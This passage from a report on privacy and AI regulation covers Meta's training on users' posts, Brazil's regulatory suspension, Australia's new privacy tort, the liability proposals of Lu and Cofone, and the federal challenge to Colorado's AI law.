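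However, an objection applies only to future training and does not remove a post's influence from a model already trained on it. Meta automatically includes people who never see the notice, and this default probably matters more than any other detail. *Meta’s AI Chats Update & Privacy Backlash*, a marketing blog post from Nutech Digital, reports that only 7% of Meta users surveyed by the privacy group noyb wanted the company to use their data for AI. The survey should be read with some caution because noyb has campaigned against the training. But if the results are even roughly right, a consent rule would have left Meta with a small fraction of the posts it can now use.

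### Brazil's suspension

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on users' posts immediately, and the suspension lasted two months. Brazil's data-protection law resembles the GDPR and also recognises legitimate interests as a basis for using personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* gives the regulator's reasons. People had posted mainly for friends and family, often years before Meta changed its policy, so they could not have expected this use. Photographs and posts can also reveal religion, politics or sexuality, and legitimate interests is not a sufficient basis for using such data in Brazil.

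The regulator also compared Meta's treatment of Brazilians with that of Europeans, who had received emails and notifications about the change. Brazilians could learn of it only from Meta's online privacy centre, and had to go through eight steps to reach the objection form.

Meta asked the regulator to reconsider, but on 10 July the regulator refused because the company had given no dates for its promised improvements. The regulator lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days in advance and provide a simpler form that people without Meta accounts could also use. Meta still could not use data about anyone under 18. The regulator expressly left open whether legitimate interests can justify AI training at all, and it did not explain what would happen to data that Meta might already have used.

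Meta complied even though the penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, or roughly two seconds of its 2024 revenue. A regulator willing to stop a product may therefore not need large fines, at least when the company wants to keep doing business in the country.

### Changes in 2026

Meta has since extended its use of personal data, mostly outside Europe. In June 2026, Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* announced that the company would use data from other companies' websites, such as purchases, to personalise users' feeds and Meta AI's answers as well as advertisements. Someone who buys a tent might see more camping videos. Users can switch this personalisation off, but Meta removed a separate setting that let them disconnect the data from their accounts. The change began in the United States and some other countries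 in July. Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses* described a worldwide release with a few exceptions.

Meta collects much of this data through software that other companies install on their websites. In February 2026 a German appeals court ordered Meta to pay four Instagram users €1,500 each over the same kind of software, and to stop processing the data it had gathered about them (Oberlandesgericht Dresden, *Meta Konzern zu Schadensersatz und Unterlassung verurteilt*, 2026). The users did not have to show that they had lost money, which American privacy plaintiffs often must do.

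Another dispute over AI training began in October, when Meta published new terms. *Персональні дані для штучного інтелекту Meta*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, reports that the terms extend Meta's rights over the content of business accounts, including material from websites linked to those accounts. Cole (2026) writes in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that people in the EU and the UK can object to some of the uses "for now". Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) reports that the Norwegian regulator told users they could opt out but that it was almost impossible to be sure the opt-out had worked. One difficulty is that people who object can still appear in photographs posted by friends who haven't.

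The EU, the UK and South Korea seem to have remained exempt from chat-based advertising until at least June 2026, when Nutech Digital's updated article still listed them. The article also reports that 36 American advocacy groups had asked the FTC to stop the practice, arguing that an earlier settlement with the agency requires Meta to assess the privacy risks first. The FTC had not announced any action by June 2026.

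### How many countries have privacy and AI laws?

Most countries now have a data-protection law. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 172 in early 2025, up from 162 two years earlier. UN Trade and Development's widely quoted count of 137 out of 194 countries dates from 2021. Greenleaf also counts some self-governing territories separately and includes laws that bind only the state or only companies.

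Binding AI laws are much rarer, and counts differ because people disagree about what qualifies. About 30 countries have a general AI statute with enforceable duties: the EU's 27 members, plus South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, whose laws took effect in early 2026. China has binding rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, but no single statute. Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no penalties, so it isn't included in this count. Few of these laws would have changed what Meta did with people's posts. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't give people a right to refuse the use of their data.

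The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in June 2024 when the same committee cancelled a meeting on it shortly before the start. Two disputes hindered both bills. Companies want a federal law to replace state laws, but California in particular opposes this, and legislators disagree about whether individuals should be able to sue.

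Neither bill would clearly have stopped the training, because both excluded publicly available information. A broad federal law can therefore have the same gap as the state laws.

### Laws that protect little

A country can have a modern data-protection law that does little to protect its residents. Serbia's 2018 law closely follows the GDPR and includes the right to object. Yet Jovanović reports in *Meta bez obaveštenja trenira veštačku inteligenciju na podacima građana Balkana* that Meta trained its AI on the data of people in Serbia and neighbouring countries without notifying them. The maximum fine for a company under the Serbian law is 2 million dinars, or about €17,000. Under the GDPR, the maximum would be 4% of Meta's worldwide revenue, or billions of euros.

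Some countries also lack a regulator to impose even small fines. Chile passed a data-protection law in 1999 but did not vote to create a specialised authority until 2024, so for 25 years people had to take companies to court themselves. Indonesia's law became fully binding in October 2024, but a year later the government had not set up the agency meant to enforce it. Exemptions also weaken data-protection laws, especially exemptions for the state, such as those in India's new law.

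However, small fines don't always mean weak enforcement. Lee reported for Asia Economy that South Korea's regulator fined Meta only 6.6 million won (about $5,000) in 2023 for trying to restrict its services for people who refused to share data for personalised advertising. The regulator also ordered Meta to change the practice. In November 2024 it fined Meta a further 21.6 billion won (about $15 million) over sensitive data, such as religion and political views, that the company had made available to advertisers. The regulator has also gone further than most in AI cases. According to IAPP, in January 2025 it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model built with data about 40 million people who had not consented. This remedy is much stronger than an objection form because it applies to data the model has already used.

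South Korea's AI statute is weaker than its privacy enforcement. It took effect on 22 January 2026 (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*). The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In August the privacy regulator consulted the public on reforming data protection for AI (PIPC, 2026).

Europe's enforcement record is mixed. An Italian authority fined Meta $887 million over a Facebook feature that had access to photos and videos on Android phones to suggest ones to post, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Italy fines Meta $887 million over unauthorized access of user data*. But Pesch argues that regulators and courts have been too ready to accept AI companies' assurances, and the Cologne case supports this.

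### Does weak law explain the difference?

Brazil provides the best evidence that law affects how Meta treats people. Brazilians got emails and a simpler form after the regulator intervened, although the statute and the company stayed the same between June and September 2024. Claybaugh's evidence also supports this, since she said the legal situation in Europe was the reason Europeans had an option that Australians lacked.

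Meta seems to respond less to the wording of the law than to regulators that have already acted against it or seem likely to. Britain's rules on legitimate interests are much the same as the EU's, but Meta announced in September 2024 that it would train AI on British posts, seven months before it made the same announcement for the EU. Brazil and South Korea both have general data-protection laws, but when Meta began using AI chats for advertising, it exempted South Korea and not Brazil. Serbia copied much of the GDPR, but Meta gave no notice there.

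Other things could also explain part of the pattern. The EU is a rich market of about 450 million people, so Meta has more reason to satisfy its regulators than Serbia's. Well-funded campaigners such as noyb also file complaints in the EU within days of a change. Meta may have delayed some features for commercial reasons, or because they weren't ready for a particular language or country. One company in seven places is too small a sample to separate these causes, and the differences may be temporary.

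Meta also sometimes offers choices that no law requires. For example, it lets Americans refuse the use of their shopping data in Meta AI's answers, probably to keep the trust of some users who might otherwise leave or complain to Congress.

The comparison covers only notice and choice. Nobody has measured whether the training harmed Europeans less than Australians, and if few Europeans objected, Meta trained its models on nearly as large a share of their posts as of Australians' posts. The difference is greater for chat-based advertising, because Meta initially did not introduce it in the EU.

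### Products that arrive late

Strict rules can also keep useful products from people. Meta AI launched in the United States in 2023 but reached the EU only in March 2025, after regulators' concerns delayed it, according to ARY News' *Meta to use public posts, AI interactions to train models in EU* (2025). Australians and Pakistanis had been able to use it since April 2024. InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI* reports that Meta also decided in July 2024 not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the EU's privacy and AI laws.

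During the dispute, Meta suspended the generative AI features that Brazilians were already using, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp, and when the regulator lifted its order, the company would not say whether the features would return, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Meta also says that its product will be worse for people if its models can't learn from what they post. It says it needs European posts to teach its AI local dialects, humour and customs. This is plausible, particularly for smaller languages with little text online, and it would benefit everyone who speaks the language, including those who object to Meta using their posts.

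But Meta chose some of these delays. The Irish regulator's concerns in 2024 were about training on Europeans' posts, so Meta could have offered Europeans a chatbot trained on other data. It eventually did so in March 2025, two months before it began training on their posts. Europeans could use ChatGPT and other free chatbots in the meantime, so the wait probably did little harm to most of them.

Delays can be useful if they give a company time to fix problems. According to *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta's AI agent, Muse, reached Britain only on 24 November 2026, amid security concerns about which user data it may be accessing. An agent that can read the wrong messages does more harm than a late set of stickers, so the drawbacks of waiting have to be weighed separately for each product.

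## Australia's privacy tort and other ways to close the gap

Australians could not refuse Meta's use of their public posts, but since 10 June 2025 they have been able to sue a person or company that seriously invades their privacy. The new tort doesn't mention AI, but it isn't limited to a list of forbidden practices, so it might apply to harms that legislators didn't foresee.

Australia previously had no generally recognised claim of this kind. In *Waller v Barrett* (2024), a court in Victoria awarded A$30,000 for invasion of privacy without relying on a statute. However, the Human Rights Law Centre's *Victorian Court Recognises Invasion of Privacy as Actionable Right* notes that higher courts still needed to consider the question.

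### What a claimant must prove

Under the Act, as published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), a claimant must prove five things:

1. The defendant intruded on the claimant's seclusion or misused information about the claimant. Intrusion includes watching, listening to or recording private activities. Misuse includes collecting, using or disclosing information, whether or not it is true.
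2. A person in the claimant's position would reasonably have expected privacy. The court may consider the technology the defendant used, the claimant's own conduct, and how far the information was already public.
3. The defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. Under the Criminal Code, from which the Act borrows the term, reckless people know of a substantial risk and take it without justification. Carelessness is not enough.
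4. The invasion was serious. The court may consider how much offence, distress or harm to dignity it was likely to cause an ordinary person, and whether the defendant should have known this or acted out of malice.
5. The public interest in the claimant's privacy outweighs any competing public interest, such as free expression, open justice or the prevention of crime.

The claimant doesn't have to prove damage, a requirement that defeats many American privacy claims. Damages for distress and other non-financial loss, together with any punitive damages, can't exceed A$478,550 or the maximum for such loss in defamation cases, whichever is higher. Compensation for financial loss has no cap. A court can also order the defendant to apologise, hand over profits or destroy the material.

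Express or implied consent is a defence, which may help companies whose users have clicked "agree". Adults must normally sue within a year of learning about the invasion and within three years of the invasion itself. A court can extend the deadline to at most six years after the invasion, so someone who learns of a hidden use of their data after seven years has no claim.

### Who can't be sued

The tort has wide exemptions. It doesn't apply to police forces or intelligence agencies, or to other public bodies that act in good faith. A welfare department whose software mistook one person for another, as happened in Telangana, would probably be exempt. So is anyone under 18, which means a girl can't use the tort to sue a classmate who makes a nude deepfake of her.

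Journalists are exempt from the tort when they gather or publish news and comment, even if they break their own professional code. Media companies won this exemption in late 2024 over the objections of law professors Barbara McDonald and David Rolph, according to QLS Proctor's *A new cause of action for serious invasions of privacy* (2025). McDonald had led an official inquiry into such a tort a decade earlier. In *NSW privacy law and the new tort of serious invasion of privacy* (2026), she writes that the journalists' exemption reduces people's protection, and that the exemptions for public bodies leave people exposed to excessive or unlawful use of official powers.

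### The first cases

The first published decision on the tort came in October 2025, in *Kurraba Group v Williams*. The Association of Corporate Counsel reports that a neighbour who opposed a property company's plans had set up a website attacking the company and published private wedding photographs of its chief executive. The District Court of New South Wales thought he had misused the photographs to suggest drunkenness and moral delinquency. It made a temporary order requiring him to take down what he had published about the company and its plans, and to publish nothing more. To get the order, the claimants only had to show that there was a serious question to be tried.

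A second case could have tested the journalists' exemption. Brittany Groth, the wife of a senior Victorian politician, sued the *Herald Sun* over articles about how the couple's relationship began. The newspaper apologised and settled in November 2025, before the court ruled on whether the articles counted as journalism. In July 2026 the restaurateur Maurice Terzini sued the broadcaster Nine and his former wife over reporting about his family.

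After the tort's first year, the lawyers Leder and Ferrali wrote that there had been fewer claims than expected and that no court had given a final judgment. None of these three cases concerns AI or a company's use of customer data, so any statement about how the tort would apply to AI is a prediction based on its wording.

### Four situations under the tort

| Element | Stranger named by smart glasses | Home address given out by a chatbot | Randomised grocery price | Manipulative farewell from a companion chatbot |
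|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion or misuse | Probably passes | Passes | Probably fails | Fails if the message is a stock line |
| Expectation of privacy | Depends on what the name reveals | Depends on how well hidden the address was | Fails | Passes only for things the user confided |
| Intent or recklessness | Passes against the wearer, doubtful against the maker | Passes against the user, doubtful against the company | The company meant to vary prices, but not to invade privacy | Depends on whether the company knew about the tactic |
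| Seriousness | Doubtful if nothing follows | Passes if she is in hiding | Fails | Probably fails |
| Public interest | Favours her | Usually favours her | Not reached | Not reached |

If a stranger's smart glasses identify a woman in the street, her claim would probably be for misuse of information, because the software measures her face to find her name. The wearer would argue that she was in public and that her name is no secret. The leading British case, *Campbell v MGN* (2004), suggests that this argument isn't always enough. The model Naomi Campbell won by three votes to two after a newspaper published details of her addiction treatment, with photographs of her leaving a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. British rulings don't bind Australian judges, though Leder and Ferrali consider them an obvious guide. On this reasoning, the woman has a plausible claim if the glasses identify her outside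 a clinic, but probably not if she is in a bakery queue.

The claim over the home address is strongest for someone hiding from a violent former partner. She could sue the person who looked her up, if she can find him. To win against the chatbot's maker, she would have to show that the company was reckless, because it never decided to disclose her address. Press reports that the chatbot gives out addresses would help, because they make it hard for the company to deny knowing about the risk. Her claim against the company would fail if it had never checked, because that would only be careless.

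The same Act made doxxing a crime, punishable by up to six years in prison, but only if reasonable people would regard the way someone distributes the personal details as menacing or harassing. A chatbot's neutral answer to a question is unlikely to meet that test.

The random grocery price reveals nothing about the shopper. If the shop had based the price on a profile of her finances, she could show that it had used private information, but a court would be unlikely to consider an extra 80 cents serious.

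A chatbot that says "before you go, I want to say one more thing" doesn't use private information either. If it mentioned the user's dead mother to stop him leaving, it would be using something he had confided, but the company would probably argue that he consented by telling the chatbot about her so that it could talk about her. No court has decided whether that consent extends to manipulation.

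### Lu's assessments, rights and disclosures

Lu would put duties on companies before anyone is hurt. A company would have to assess each AI system before release and keep reassessing it afterwards, with a named employee in charge. It would estimate how many people the system may affect, check for harm to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and look at effects on particular groups. It would also assess how the harm accumulates over time and in combination with other companies' systems. Then it would look for less harmful alternatives, check whether they are feasible, justify its choice, and document how it is reducing the remaining harm. It would have to report systems with significant harms to a regulator.

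People would also get rights over how AI uses their data. Companies would need people's opt-in consent for the most intrusive uses, such as biometric identification, and would have to let them opt out of less intrusive ones, such as behavioural marketing. Companies couldn't charge people more for refusing.

Finally, companies would have to label harmful systems, tell people in advance how a system will use their data, and publish summaries of their assessments. Australia is about to introduce a modest version of this. By 11 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people.

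The opt-in rule would make the biggest difference to smart glasses. Lu would apply it in public places too, and passers-by will not have opted in, so a company could hardly sell glasses that name strangers. A hobbyist who builds such glasses at home would probably not be covered, because the duties fall on companies and other organisations.

The assessments are less certain to change anything. Lu wants companies to fix the harms they find, but a company could complete all eight items, conclude that its chatbot's farewells keep lonely people online, and explain why it prefers not to change them. The regulator would at least know about the farewells. Lu argues that bans are hard to write now because the harms vary so much with context, and that such records help legislators write them later.

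### Cofone's liability for harm

Cofone (2023) argues in *The Privacy Fallacy* that consent and compliance procedures are the problem. In this view, privacy law borrows from contract law, as though people bargained over their data, and companies can follow its procedures and still do harm. For example, after a lawsuit over housing discrimination, Facebook removed a filter that let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", but advertisers could still choose people who liked Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network.

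Cofone would make companies liable for the consequences of using data even if they had followed every specific rule. In an article for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Cofone compares this with driving. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and has working headlights can still be negligent, because no legislator can list every dangerous thing a driver might do.

Courts would compensate victims for the loss of privacy itself as well as for any fraud or violence that followed. The amount would depend on how badly the victim was hurt rather than on the company's conduct. Because many of these harms are small and spread over many people, Cofone expects class actions to work best.

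The main difference from the Australian tort is that a claimant might not need to prove recklessness, which would help the woman whose address a chatbot gave out. Other chatbots refused such requests, which is good evidence that a careful company could have prevented the harm. The chatbot's maker would still argue that her pursuer could have found the address on a people-search site, and she would have to persuade the court that the chatbot made a difference.

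Cofone's theory is less useful for the random price, which involves almost no personal information. It fits manipulation better because Cofone counts loss of autonomy as a harm, but judges would still have to put a value on an unwanted minute with a chatbot.

### Bans on single practices

Legislators can also ban one practice at a time, as several American states have done with surveillance pricing and with some chatbot features for children. Companies then know exactly what to avoid, and officials can enforce the ban without proving that anyone was hurt.

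| Remedy | Stranger named by smart glasses | Home address given out by a chatbot | Randomised grocery price | Manipulative farewell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu's duties and rights | Company needs her to opt in | She can have her data excluded, if she knows to ask | Company may have to assess and disclose the test | User may be able to switch it off |
| Cofone's liability | Company pays if the court treats lost anonymity as harm | Good claim, but causation is disputed | Weak claim | Possible class action |
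| Narrow ban | No matching of faces without consent | No private home addresses on request | Same price for everyone at the same time | No pleas after a goodbye |

Of these remedies, only bans clearly cover all four situations, and only because someone has already described those situations. A slightly different practice may fall outside the wording, as random prices fall outside most bans on surveillance pricing. McDonald suggests that legislators consider targeted laws alongside the tort for technologies such as face recognition and deepfakes. That combination seems sensible because bans suit practices that legislators can define and that have little value, such as pleading with a user who has said goodbye, while the tort covers some invasions nobody thought to ban.

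### Do voluntary codes change conduct?

Companies can follow a voluntary code without waiting for a legislature, and a code can describe good practice in more detail than a statute. But companies can also ignore it, which is Lu's complaint about Japan's guidelines. Cofone makes a similar point about the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American standard for considering harm in context. Organisations adopt it only if they want to or face market pressure, and that pressure is unlikely where the harm is spread thinly across many people.

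There is little direct evidence about how codes of ethics affect conduct, and most of it is discouraging. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers what they would do in 11 ethically difficult situations at work. Telling them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, made no detectable difference to their answers. The experiment tested what people said they would do after one reading, so a code might still have some effect when an employer trains staff in it and enforces it.

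*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration. On average, the companies earned about half the available points. The scores relied on what companies had made public and don't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

Companies sometimes restrain themselves, as xAI's rivals did over home addresses, but one careless company can be enough to expose a person in hiding.

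Codes matter more when the law gives them some force. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, and a court may use an industry code as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Objections to wider liability

A company that can't tell what a court will consider harmful may withdraw useful products or delete lawful speech. The injunction in the *Kurraba* case lends some support to this worry, because it stopped a man from publishing anything about a development he opposed. The judge regarded his campaign as extortion, and the order also rested on claims of defamation and intimidation. Even so, a less wealthy opponent of another development might read about the order and keep quiet.

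The Australian Act answers part of the objection. Claimants must prove that the public interest favours them, and a court must give particular regard to the public interest in publication before it restrains someone from publishing. Cofone's broader liability has fewer obvious limits. People still drive even though negligence law is vague too, but they can recognise an injury such as a broken leg. Developers have much less idea which inferences a judge will consider harmful, and they would have to wait years for enough rulings to find out.

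Class actions can also seem to benefit lawyers more than victims. Lawyers received $97.5 million of Facebook's $650 million face recognition settlement in Illinois, while people who filed claims got roughly $400 each. That seems reasonable for people who could never have afforded to sue alone. The greater danger in Australia may be too few lawsuits, because the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. The best-known claimants so far are a politician's wife, a property executive and a restaurateur, who may be better able to take that risk than most people.

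A more serious concern is that a class action could ruin a company, but judges can keep penalties in proportion. In October 2025 an Australian court ordered a pathology company, Australian Clinical Labs, to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach that affected 223,000 people. The theoretical maximum was more than A$495 billion, and the company's penalty was about A$26 per person. Because it is a civil penalty, the money goes to the government rather than the patients.

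Some harms may also be too small to be worth preventing. An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a test for negligence in 1947 that is useful here: a person should take a precaution if its burden, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$. When a practice affects $N$ people, the condition becomes

$$B < N \times P \times L$$

Suppose a manipulative farewell keeps a million users in an app for 82 seconds longer than they wanted. Together they lose almost 23,000 hours, and the company could delete the message in an afternoon. The harm to each user is tiny, but preventing it is clearly worthwhile. Weighing burden against benefit in the same way is a reason not to require a full impact assessment from a small shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours. Lu admits that the costs of these proposals need more research.

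### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

American states that adopt any of these remedies may have to defend them against the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. The department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026).

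An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law.

Supporters of an override argue that a company serving the whole country has to follow the strictest state's rules, so one state's legislators effectively decide for everyone. That is a good argument for a single federal standard but a poor one for the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

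### Colorado's AI discrimination law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive American statute on algorithmic discrimination. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) explains that the law covers "high-risk" systems that help make decisions in education, employment, financial services, health care and housing. Employers that use them would need risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

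The law would probably not apply to any of the four situations above, because none involves a decision of this kind. But it is among the closest American equivalents to Lu's proposals, and its history casts doubt on one of Lu's arguments. Lu chose procedural duties over bans partly because American industry would resist bans. Colorado's law mostly imposed procedural duties but still met strong resistance. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 9 April xAI sued to block it.

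xAI argues that an AI model is a form of protected expression. It also claims that the law is too vague and burdens trade between states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The trade argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. The speech argument is stronger for a chatbot's answers than for a score that ranks job applicants.

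On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules.

In its press release, the Justice Department argues that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, which the department says forces them to discriminate. It also exempts some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

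The argument about unintentional differences would affect much more than AI. Federal employment law has restricted hiring tests with unjustified unequal effects since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), whether or not the employer meant to discriminate. If Colorado can't apply a similar idea to software, the federal rule might be open to challenge too. The exemption for diversity is easier to attack because it deliberately treats people differently by race, and the Supreme Court has become much less tolerant of that since it ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

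AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reported that a federal court had paused enforcement of the law. It also described a compromise bill, SB 26-189, that would drop the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and move the law's start date to January 2027. The pause did not settle whether the law was constitutional, and the bill would remove much of what made the law resemble Lu's proposals.

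xAI has had less success elsewhere. A federal court refused to suspend California's law on disclosing training data while the company's case continues, and xAI has appealed.

A state that copied Australia's tort would avoid some of these disputes. The tort doesn't single out AI, and even the 2025 moratorium largely exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology. The tort also doesn't mention race, so the equal protection argument would have little basis. Free speech would be the main difficulty, because a chatbot company could cite *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* to defend giving out an address from a county register.
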